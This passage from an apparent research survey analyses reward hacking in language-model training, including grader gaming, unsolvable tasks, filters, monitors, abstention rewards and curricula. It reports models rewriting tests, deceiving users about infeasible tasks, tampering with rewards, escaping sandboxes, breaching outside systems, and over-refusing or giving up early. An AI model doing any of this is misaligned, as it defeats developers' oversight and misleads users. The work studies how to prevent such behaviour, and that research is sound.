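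The model could collect the bonus on top of its reward for quality, as with the word "silver" in Prime Intellect's experiments, so we can learn less from these runs about exploits that a model uses instead of solving the task.

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often a feature appears in good responses. A common feature gets reinforced along with those responses, so the model learns it sooner. Across the six runs in the table, a lower odds ratio tends to go with a later start (rank correlation −0.83). With so few runs, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

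The researchers say this pattern also holds for larger and smaller bonuses, but their figures don't fully support that. With a bonus of 0.3, the VerInstruct format had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench phrases (0.88 against 0.79), yet gaming started later for the format (step 316) than for the phrases (step 133). The same happened with a bonus of 1, where the format had an odds ratio of 0.95 and gaming started at step 262, while the phrases had an odds ratio of 0.87 and gaming started at step 70.

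The format may have taken longer because it was harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. The format also spread slowly once gaming was under way, taking about 140 steps to rise from a frequency of 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. With the standard bonus of 0.5, the HealthBench phrases rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

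The model praised itself 95% of the time when asked to, so difficulty cannot explain why self-praise started late. Self-praise may have been rare at first, or it may have taken longer because it seldom accompanied a good response.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 made gaming start earlier, at step 70 instead of 133 for the HealthBench phrases and at step 262 instead of 316 for the VerInstruct format. In these runs, though, the choice of feature affected the timing more than the size of the bonus did.

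### Gaming at low solve rates

In Wu and Tang's programming runs, successful cheating became dominant after about 25 of 200 steps. Each step used 16 prompts with 16 responses each, so by then each model had trained on only 400 prompts and 6,400 responses. Huang and colleagues' model produced 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million by iteration 450. Step counts from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which exploit took longer to emerge.

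Honest reward was scarce for Wu and Tang's models, but not because they had mastered the problems. After training in which they could not rewrite the tests, Phi-4-mini had a solve rate of 15.2% on separate LeetCode problems and Llama-3.2-3B had 6.8%. After training in which they could, the rates were 1.2% and 1.9%, measured with test rewriting disabled. The models that could rewrite the tests in training could have learned to solve more problems, but most were probably too hard for them either way.

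A model has little to gain from honest improvement when the best solve rate it can reach is low, just as when its current solve rate is already high. Wu and Tang's results therefore fit a broader version of the argument, in which exploits spread wherever there is little honest reward to gain, even at the start of a run.

The models tried to rewrite the tests from the start but lacked a version that worked, so rarity cannot explain the 25-step delay. Wu and Tang suggest that attempting honest solutions during the delay taught the models what kind of output would pass. But the limit on correct responses shortened this honest phase and made successful cheating start sooner. If the practice had been essential, successful cheating should have started later.

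Wu and Tang also tracked a signal in the models' internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. They derived it from pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. When the models could rewrite the tests, so that training could reward the exploit, the signal rose along with the rate of cheating. When they could not, it stayed level throughout training, even though they still failed most problems. Repeated failure alone doesn't seem to have made the models more inclined to take shortcuts, at least as measured by this signal.

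Gaming also emerged far from saturation in Wong and colleagues' runs, where the honest solve rate was about 35%, or 20% at the start on the hardest pool. So a model doesn't need to solve most of its tasks before it starts cheating.

However, an average solve rate of 35% does not show how much honest gain was left. If a model always solves 35 of 100 tasks and can never learn to solve the other 65, it has no honest gain left. If it instead solves each task 35% of the time and could learn to solve all of them every time, it could still gain 65 tasks honestly. An exploit that works 90% of the time would add a similar amount in both cases, 58.5 tasks in the first and 55 in the second.

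Wong and colleagues' hardest pool was probably somewhere in between. The rough reconstruction of their pools suggests that the model almost never solved about 290 of the 992 problems and solved the other 700 or so about 28% of the time. The model could still improve on those 700, unless the best rate it could reach was barely above 28%.

### What the competing explanations predict

Gaming could start late for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions for easy, hard and unsolvable tasks. The table assumes that the exploit replaces an honest solution.

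| Explanation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gains run out | Exploits stay rare because honest work already passes | Exploits spread when honest progress stalls | Exploits spread when progress stalls on the other tasks |
| A rare exploit takes time to grow | Exploits spread slowly or not at all | Exploits spread faster because few honest attempts pass | Exploits spread fastest once the model has found one |
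| The model lacks a skill that the exploit needs | Exploits stay rare unless they pass more often than honest work | Exploits spread once the model has the skill | Exploits spread once the model has the skill |
| The grader weakens on unfamiliar responses | Wrong credit can rise if the model's style changes | Wrong credit rises as responses become more unusual | Wrong credit rises in the same way, even though no response is correct |

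Unsolvable tasks are especially useful for distinguishing these explanations, because the honest gain on them is zero throughout training. If gaming on them starts late, the cause must be something other than a change in their own honest gain. Saturation can explain the late start only if honest learning on other tasks had been suppressing the exploit. A rare exploit or a missing skill can explain it even if the model trains only on unsolvable tasks.

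The published studies cannot settle the question because they report gaming over time for the whole task pool, without separating easy tasks from hard ones. A researcher could test it by keeping a fixed set of unsolvable tasks in the pool and varying how quickly the model masters the rest. If gaming grows because honest gains run out, it should start sooner on the unsolvable tasks when the other tasks are easier to master. If gaming starts late because the exploit is rare, the ease of the other tasks should make little difference, as long as the model practises the unsolvable tasks equally often.

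For now, each explanation fits some runs better than others. Rarity plausibly explains why Huang and colleagues' model took hundreds of iterations to exploit its grader with a single symbol, and why two of Wang and colleagues' runs never showed gaming. A missing skill explains the failed attempts at the start of Wu and Tang's runs and the slow spread of the fixed format.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a grader can weaken on unfamiliar responses. On ordinary answers that the matcher had rejected, fine-tuning raised their small grader's precision from 68% to 73% and the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. But misleading opening phrases, such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct, fooled it 35.0% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 21.7%, a weakness that tests on ordinary answers alone would have missed.

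The rubric-graded runs fit this explanation less well. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36.0%, the response met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the response left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted something too loosely related to the criterion. These proportions barely changed during training. If the responses had started to make the grader fail in new ways, the proportions would probably have shifted, although such broad categories could hide smaller changes.

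Wu and Tang's experiment with a limit on correct responses is still the best evidence that honest reward affects the timing of gaming. But it does not show that mastering tasks has the same effect in an ordinary run, where the signal from honest reward fades for a different reason and the model keeps the problem-solving habits it has learned.

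## Does removing unsolvable tasks remove the incentive?

Removing unsolvable tasks lowers the incentive to game the grader, but some incentive remains wherever an exploit passes more often than honest work. Developers also have trouble finding unsolvable tasks. The easiest way is to look for a pass rate of zero, but an unsolvable task's pass rate rises above zero once the model learns to exploit it.

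### How common are broken tasks?

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company froze changes to its production training environments (tasks together with the software and graders they run on) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments because they were misconfigured, contained broken tasks or allowed reward hacking, and returned them to training only after repairing them. The 10% figure doesn't show how many contained unsolvable tasks.

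According to Anthropic, training environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward function. The model misbehaved less before this training. The researchers chose the environments because they were hackable, so the experiment doesn't show what impossible tasks contribute on their own.

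Faults appear to be more common in a public training pool. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks with hidden tests. Two language models compared each check in the tests with the task description. If either model flagged a check as one that might reject a correct repair, coding agents wrote alternative repairs that followed the description and ran the tests on them. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a repair the auditing models judged reasonable.

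In one of these tasks, the description asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the test required the original developers' exact sentence. The task is faulty but not strictly unsolvable, because a model may remember or guess the sentence, so the 55% is not an estimate of how many tasks are unsolvable. The figure also depends on what the auditing models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect details without seeing the models' verdicts, and in 33 cases both judged that the task had left the detail open.

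Test sets built from public code have similar faults, although developers use them to evaluate models, not to train them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500 in the set. Three experts had already screened each problem when OpenAI created the set.

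In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. In one review, AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks out of 731. In another, software engineers found 249. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks from the first review, or 105 of the 249 from the second. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete work. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the description.

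### How developers look for them

Developers check that a task's tests fail on the original code and pass on a reference solution, which is a known repair. This catches missing files and contradictory tests. It would also catch the impossible SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that the original repair could not pass. But the reference solution often contains details that the task description leaves out, so it can pass tests that a model working from the description may not. The check missed the faults that Zhang and colleagues later found in SWE-Gym. The check also can't show whether the tests would accept a wrong repair.

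*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a typical way to filter a coding agent's training tasks. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task four times. The developers removed the tasks it solved every time and kept about 5,000 that it solved only sometimes. They also kept 1,000 that it never solved, so that the training set would not be too easy. Four failures can't show whether a task is hard or broken, so those 1,000 could include both kinds.

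The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a task's description is clear and whether the tests match it. The judge can explore the task's files, run commands and read the tests. When it was given examples and the reference repair, its verdicts on whether the tests matched the description had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% against human labels. Training on the tasks it approved improved a model's results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

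Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Earlier, the company had also produced environments faster than it could vet them.

### What a pass rate hides

If a task is impossible and the model knows no exploit for it, every attempt scores 0. The task teaches the model nothing, and a pass-rate filter drops it. Removing the task saves computation and prevents the model from finding an exploit for it later, but it doesn't correct anything the model has already learned.

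If the model exploits an unsolvable task in 30% of its attempts, the task looks moderately hard. A filter that makes eight attempts and drops only tasks with eight failures or eight passes will keep it about 94% of the time. If the exploit rate rises to 99%, the filter will usually drop the task because the model seems to have mastered it. The filter therefore tends to remove an unsolvable task before the exploit appears or after the model uses it almost every time, but keep it in between, when training on the task reinforces the exploit.

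Zhang and colleagues measured a similar blind spot for tests that reject correct repairs. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 512 SWE-Gym tasks eight times, then trained it on those tasks. Of the tasks it had never solved, 74% had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it had sometimes solved. The table shows how much each set of faulty tasks contributed to the mixed groups, the only groups that could change the model.

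| Tasks with a faulty test | Number | Share of all tasks | Share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Dropping every task the model had never solved would remove 40% of the faulty tasks, but only 4% of the mixed groups that came from faulty tasks. In one task that would remain, all eight responses in a group added the warning the description required. Two reproduced the original developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. The update favoured the remembered sentence over equally good repairs.

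The researchers also trained the model on the set without its never-solved tasks, and on a set of audited tasks that matched the original in size and difficulty. Averaged over two benchmarks, the model improved by 1.4 percentage points with the original tasks, 0.9 with the filtered set and 3.9 with the audited one. Each figure comes from only three runs, but every run on the audited tasks improved more than every run on the original ones. This is good evidence that filtering tasks by pass rate doesn't replace checking their tests, but it isn't evidence about cheating, because the benchmarks' tests can also accept wrong repairs.

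A model can also pass an unfair task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A filter based on such a model's pass rate would keep the task.

### Filtering before the model learns an exploit

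A pass-rate filter works better when pass rates are measured on the starting model, if that model doesn't yet use exploits. Every attempt at an impossible task then scores 0, so the filter drops the task, even if it would later be easy to exploit. The filter will be less reliable if the model learned exploits in earlier training.

An early filter also removes tasks that the model could have learned to solve. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the model starts with a 10% solve rate on the 30 medium tasks. A filter that drops a task after four failures would remove about 20 of them, and one that requires 16 failures would remove five or six. Losing 20 medium tasks would remove 10 of the 15 points that the model could gain honestly from all 30. The model would also have fewer opportunities to cheat, since an exploit passes more often than honest work on medium tasks, but it would learn less.

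Real training pools contain many such tasks. In the collection from which Zhang and colleagues drew their original set, the starting model had failed 54% of tasks in all eight attempts. During training, the model earned the reward in 7.6% of its attempts on never-solved tasks that passed the audit, compared with 0.8% on those with faulty tests. The auditing models distinguished many hard tasks from broken ones without seeing the pass rates, which could not be used to tell them apart.

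A developer could retest the rejected tasks with a later version of the model and restore any it could now solve. But if the model had learned a general exploit by then, its responses to impossible tasks would also start to pass, so the developer would need to check whether the accepted responses were real solutions, not just count them.

Repairing a task avoids some of this loss. Zhang and colleagues asked language models to add the missing requirement to the task description without revealing the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs produced a task that passed a new audit. On those tasks, the starting model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Adding a single sentence to one task raised the model's successes from zero to seven. Repair can therefore create honest gain, while removal can only take away exploit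 gain. However, repair can't help when the task itself is impossible.

### What remains after removal

Late in the 100-task example, the ten impossible tasks account for 9 of the 19.5 points of exploit gain. Removing them leaves 10.5 points, all from medium tasks that the model solves 55% of the time and could exploit 90% of the time. The table compares removal with other changes at the same stage. The repair row assumes that the ten tasks are changed so that they can be solved at most 60% of the time, although the model can't solve them yet. The monitor rows use the earlier monitor, which cancels the reward for half of successful exploits.

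| Change late in the run | Honest gain | Exploit gain | Exploit gain ÷ honest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 19.5 | 7.2 |
| Remove the ten impossible tasks | 2.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Repair the ten tasks | 8.7 | 19.5 | 2.2 |
| Add a monitor | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Remove the tasks and add a monitor | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the unsolvable tasks almost halves the ratio. At the start of the run, it would have lowered the ratio only from 1.3 to 1.1, because most of the exploit gain then came from tasks that the model could learn to solve.

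Removal and monitoring work better together because each reduces the incentive to exploit on tasks where the other doesn't. The monitor lowers the exploit's success rate to 45%, which is below the honest solve rate on medium tasks but above the solve rate of zero on impossible ones. Removing the impossible tasks as well brings the incentive to exactly zero, but only if every medium task has the same solve rate. In a real pool, the model would solve some medium tasks less than 45% of the time, so some incentive would remain.

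The closest evidence from training also suggests that removing unsolvable tasks helps only partly. Cheating still took over in six of ten runs when Wong and colleagues used their easiest pool of problems, which probably left out many that the model almost never solved.

The grader also still accepts ordinary errors after an audit for solvability. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 distinct accepted repairs in the audited tasks and classed 26% as wrong, identifying for each of these a concrete case in which it broke existing behaviour. These errors were common at every level of difficulty. They then wrote new tests that caught some of the errors, and applied the tests to repairs from runs that had not used those tests. On the affected tasks, the new tests rejected about 19% of the accepted repairs throughout training. The share did not grow as the model improved, but the runs lasted only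 80 steps and the model was far from mastering its tasks.

A solvable task may also let the model look up the answer. Before training, the Qwen Team removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access where a task did not need it. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the model still retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts and 41% for attempts that tampered with the evaluation software.

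The team then combined its task-quality judge with monitoring of the model's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures reflect both measures, but the monitoring probably accounts for much of the fall in cheating because it targets the behaviour directly.

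Developers can also search for exploits before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi language model, describes adversarial screening of its coding environments that found many exploits that had not appeared in training and that the team's existing clean-up did not cover. A task can have a fair description, a working solution and tests that accept every correct repair, and still contain a way to cheat.

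### Rewarding an honest report of failure

Developers can instead keep impossible tasks in training and reward the model for saying that it can't complete them. This matters after deployment, when users will sometimes ask for impossible things. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct answers trains a model to answer even when it should abstain. It cites tests in which additional reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24%, an average over only two pairs of models.

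Evaluations create a similar problem when they give a model no honest way to finish. Anthropic now advises outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its models to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, models often look for other routes and may go beyond the permitted scope. In an incident Anthropic disclosed later, a model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

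OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, on tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks lacked necessary network or hardware access, or were too large to complete. In other tasks, the researchers disabled a tool or removed an important part of the user's request. The table compares the model with its predecessor, o3, on four evaluations.

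| Evaluation | Measure | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 9% | 87% |
| AbstentionBench (unanswerable or unclear questions) | Appropriate abstentions | 53% | 44% |

In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. Three of the evaluations closely resemble OpenAI's training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which resembles those tasks less, the improvement was much smaller.

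These results concern false claims to the user more than attempts to fool a grader. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the impossible repair tasks unless it could hand them to a person. A model that has learned to admit failure may still cheat if only a passing test counts as success.

Models can also exploit a reward for honesty. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model was gaming such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The company discarded three days of training, partly for this reason, and changed the environments.

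### How much should admitting failure pay?

In the 100-task example, an exploit on an impossible task earns 0.9 points on average, so admitting failure must earn more than 0.9 to be the better choice. But if the model could collect that reward on any task, it would also earn more by giving up than by working honestly wherever its solve rate was below 90%. At the start of the run, that includes every easy and medium task.

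A smaller reward for admitting failure doesn't solve the problem. At 0.3 points, admitting failure would still earn less than the exploit on impossible tasks. On medium tasks at the start, where honest attempts earn 0.1 on average, admitting failure would earn three times as much as trying. The model might then stop attempting tasks it could have learned to solve.

Developers can avoid this conflict by giving the reward only on tasks they know are impossible. OpenAI knew which these were because it had created the obstacles. If admitting failure on the ten impossible tasks earned 1 point, the exploit would offer no advantage there. Once the model had learned to report these failures, the ratio of exploit gain to honest gain would be 3.9, the same as if the tasks had been removed. The model would also have practised what to do when a task is impossible. But the method can't help with impossible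 tasks that developers haven't identified, where an honest report would still score 0.

### Do models then give up too early?

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a model can choose between a guaranteed payment and an attempt that may fail. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and then earns *r*, while the guaranteed payment is *b*, attempting pays more on average when

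*pr* > *b*.

In one of their experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned a reward for saying "I don't know" to grade-school math problems. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so if a correct answer earned 1 point, the break-even reward would be about 0.7. The model kept answering when the reward was below that level. When the reward was high enough, it ended up answering at most a fifth of the test problems, although it could solve most of them at the start.

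A model that stops trying also loses the practice that could have made trying worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race, in which the model's attempts must improve before it abandons them for the guaranteed reward. In experiments with logic puzzles, they first trained a model with a relatively high reward for successful attempts, then cut that reward once its success rate had risen. The model kept giving the verdict that required a checked attempt in at least 67% of the relevant cases. When the lower reward applied from the start, the figure fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. If the same holds for rewarding admissions of failure, developers should keep the reward for admitting failure small until the model has had time to learn the harder tasks.

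*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so if a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 2*p* − 1 on average. Abstaining earns the negative of this, 1 − 2*p*, so it earns as much as a correct answer when every other attempt fails and loses 1 point when they all succeed.

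This formula leaves the break-even point at a success rate of 50%, the same as if abstaining always earned 0, and only strengthens the incentive to abstain below that rate and to attempt the task above it. On a hard task that the model could eventually solve, the incentive to give up would therefore be strongest while all its attempts were still failing. The formula also works badly once exploits have spread. If 90% of the attempts at an impossible task are exploits that the grader accepts, an honest admission of failure loses 0.8 points.

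*Abstain-R1* (2026) scores answerable and unanswerable questions differently to discourage the model from giving up. The model loses points if it refuses an answerable question. On an unanswerable one, it gets 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. This method relies on correct labels, because the model would lose points for an honest refusal if developers had wrongly labelled the question as answerable.

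For large deployed models, the evidence on giving up too early is indirect. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports the shares of correct and incorrect answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These imply that gpt-5-thinking left about 5% of questions unanswered and o3 left none, while their accuracy was 55% and 54%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini left about 52% unanswered, compared with 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini, yet its accuracy was only two percentage points lower (22% against 24%). If the two small models could correctly answer about the same number of questions, the newer one mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

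Factual recall is a weak test of this problem, though, because more effort rarely helps a model that doesn't know a fact. In programming, a model that gives up after two failed attempts might have succeeded on the third. Deception rates on infeasible tasks can't reveal this kind of error either. Measuring it would require giving the model hard tasks that are known to be solvable and counting how often it reports that they are impossible.

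Later models sometimes stop to ask for confirmation they don't need. OpenAI found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking and included an evaluation for it in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The behaviour could be a side effect of rewarding models for admitting that they can't continue, but it could equally come from training them to check with users before they act.

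## How do task mix and task order change the incentive?

A developer can change the incentive to game a grader without changing the grader itself. Which tasks the model trains on, and when, affects how much reward it could still gain from honest work and from exploits. A curriculum is a rule for choosing the tasks and their timing. Developers mostly use curricula to speed up training and raise accuracy, and most comparisons of curricula measure only accuracy.

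### How the main curricula work

**Easy to hard.** Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, divided tasks into four levels, from trivial to hard. They used existing labels where they could, such as the number of steps in a plan, and otherwise the model's error rate over 20 attempts. In the traditional version of this curriculum, training moves up a level at fixed points and never returns. Models can then forget the earlier levels, so the researchers proposed schedules that mix the levels and shift the proportions gradually. In their "cosine" schedule, the chance of drawing a task from level *k*, where 0 is trivial and 3 is hard, is proportional to

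α(3 − *k*) + (1 − α)*k*,

where α falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during the run. At the start, half the tasks are trivial and none are hard. At the end, half are hard and none are trivial. Their "Gaussian" schedule centres on a point that moves up the difficulty scale, with settings for how fast it moves and how many neighbouring levels it includes.

Another way to start with easier work is to shorten the task. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a "reverse curriculum" in which the model first continues a worked solution from near its end. The starting point then moves back until the model solves the whole problem. This can help the model earn reward honestly on a hard task, but it requires a correct solution, which an impossible task doesn't have.

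**Tasks near a 50% pass rate.** *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) selects training problems by pass rate. The model attempts each candidate problem 16 times, and the software keeps the problem if the pass rate falls within set limits, such as 30% to 70%. This continues until the software has 16 problems for the next update. A reward of 0 or 1 has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the pass rate *p* is 50%.

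Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for this choice. They measure the distance between the starting model and the best policy it could reach under a penalty of strength β for changing its behaviour. They state that this distance is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²), where *p* is the pass rate, and conclude that the model can learn most from problems it passes about 50% of the time. The formula is a good approximation when β is large, but the true distance can be smaller when β is small. With *p* = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the stated minimum is 12.5, but the paper's exact formula gives about 4.3. At that β, the exact distance peaks at a pass rate of about 10%. The better argument for tasks of middling difficulty is that a GRPO update is largest when half the responses in a group pass.

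*LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers filter its training questions before each stage of training. The current model attempts every question eight times. The developers drop the questions it answers correctly all eight times as trivial, and those it never answers correctly as impossible or too noisy, although some of these may only be hard.

**Adding new tasks.** Developers can also test new tasks on the current model and add those of suitable difficulty. This restores the reward available from solving tasks honestly, while the other methods only redistribute attempts within an existing pool. It also introduces graders that have not yet been tested under training pressure.

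### What curricula do for accuracy

With Bae and colleagues' 30–70% filter, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 30.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 26.3% without a filter. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 41.8% with the filter and 39.6% without one. On the smaller model, filters that removed only hard problems or only easy ones did worse than no filter. Narrowing the limits to 40–60% gave about the same accuracy as 30–70% but needed many more attempts to fill a batch.

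Parashar and colleagues compared several schedules on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on the hard level of Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange stacked blocks), Countdown (a number puzzle), and the MATH collection.

| Training schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels, mixed at random | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| Hard tasks only | 0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
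| One level after another | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Tasks near a 50% solve rate | 13.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Cosine schedule | 0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian schedule, best of three settings | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |

The Gaussian schedule has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers report its best setting for each set of tasks. With other settings, its accuracy was as low as 2.0% on Blocksworld and 17.1% on Countdown. The cosine schedule is a cleaner test of order because, averaged over a run, it draws equally from all four levels, as random mixing does, and differs only in timing. It helped slightly on MATH but severely hurt performance on the hard Blocksworld tasks.

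Task order made almost no difference in a more controlled experiment. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained several small and medium-sized models on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, with the same number of updates for every curriculum. They tried easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders, then tested the models on harder problems than any in training. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, Llama-3.2-1B went from 3% before training to 28% after easy-to-hard training and 27% after random sampling. The three-billion-parameter version reached 87% either way.

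The results may differ because reward was scarcer in one experiment than in the other. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B could already solve 39% to 95% of the arithmetic problems at the levels used for training, so random sampling often produced correct answers. Parashar and colleagues' model solved 4% of the trivial Blocksworld tasks and none of the others. When they left the trivial tasks out of the mix, it never learned to solve the hard ones.

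*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of a very simple learner. The learner chooses a number and is rewarded for being close to a target and penalized for effort. A curriculum adds little if the reward gives useful feedback at any distance from the target, but learning can be extremely slow if the learner is rewarded only near it. Without the effort penalty, a learner that starts five target-widths away takes hundreds of times longer than one that starts three away. Useful curricula in effect start with a wider target.

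When effort reduces the reward, the learner may also "quit", settling on almost no effort because it rarely sees the larger reward. A curriculum can help it avoid quitting, which earns less than hitting the target. But an exploit may earn more than honest work. In the 100-task example, the exploit passes 90% of the time on medium tasks, while honest work can reach at most 60%. A curriculum that helped the model find the highest reward there would lead it to the exploit.

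### Which task orders delay gaming?

Few of these comparisons measured gaming. Parashar and colleagues describe short answers that bypass reasoning on trivial tasks as reward hacking, but they compare their schedules by accuracy. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), experts inspected 500 answers from each of four benchmarks and counted correct answers reached through clearly flawed reasoning. These were 2.5% to 4.7% less common in the paper's model than in two other reasoning models. However, the models differ in more than their curriculum, and a correct answer with bad reasoning is a milder problem than a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

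Deng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on task order. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's responses contain an exploit, and they record it in 325 runs with 33 set-ups. Their simulator assigns each task probabilities for correct, hacking and other responses. It draws a batch of responses, adjusts the probabilities using patterns learned from real runs, and repeats.

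The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight new set-ups with a model of 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by an average of 11.3%, and the predicted order of the set-ups, from earliest to latest onset, had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Predictions based on five real runs of each set-up matched the remaining runs less closely, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much from run to run.

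They then used the simulator to search for better task orders. Reordering the same tasks let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking began, and real runs confirmed the delay. Easy-to-hard order made hacking begin sooner. These results come from programming problems with two known loopholes, so the best order may differ in other settings.

The 100-task example illustrates the researchers' suggestion that exploits compete with fewer honest successes once training reaches the hard tasks. If the developer sorts the tasks by initial pass rate, the model first trains on the 60 easy tasks, where the honest gain is 30 and the exploit gain is 24. It then moves to the 30 medium tasks. If nothing it has learned carries over, the honest gain is 15 and the exploit gain is still 24. The ten impossible tasks come last, with an honest gain of 0 and an exploit gain of 9. At that stage, every accepted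 response is an exploit, and no honest successes on other tasks offset the reinforcement it receives. Random order instead spreads the impossible tasks across the run.

Wong and colleagues recommend both easier tasks and curriculum learning as ways to reduce reward hacking. In their experiments, models trained on an easier pool of tasks cheated less and started later, but the tasks came in random order. An easy-to-hard curriculum could lose that benefit once the hard tasks begin.

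### Four choices late in a run

In the late stage of the 100-task example, the model solves the easy tasks 98% of the time and the medium ones 55%. The developer could keep the pool, retire the 60 easy tasks, or replace them with 60 fresh tasks. The table assumes that the fresh tasks require skills the model has not yet learned, so it solves them at the same rates as the original tasks at the start, which were 10% for medium tasks and 50% for easy ones.

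| Choice | Honest gain | Exploit gain | Exploit gain ÷ honest gain | Exploit gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pool | 2.7 | 19.5 | 7.2 | 0.20 |
| Retire the 60 solved tasks | 1.5 | 19.5 | 13 | 0.49 |
| Replace them with 60 fresh medium tasks | 31.5 | 67.5 | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| Replace them with 60 fresh easy tasks | 31.5 | 43.5 | 1.4 | 0.44 |

Removing the solved tasks takes away 1.2 points of honest gain and no exploit gain, so the ratio of exploit gain to honest gain nearly doubles. If the number of attempts per update stays the same, the model also practises each remaining task 2.5 times as often, and the average exploit gain available per attempt more than doubles.

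Solved tasks also discourage exploits in a way the exploit gain doesn't measure. On an easy task, honest work passes 98% of the time and the exploit 90%, so a model that used the exploit everywhere would lose 4.8 points across the 60 easy tasks. Retiring those tasks removes this penalty and can also cause forgetting. When Parashar and colleagues trained their model on one difficulty level after another, its accuracy on trivial Blocksworld tasks ended at 46%, compared with 98% when the levels stayed mixed. Keeping a small share of solved tasks in each batch would reduce both problems, though some attempts would then teach the model little.

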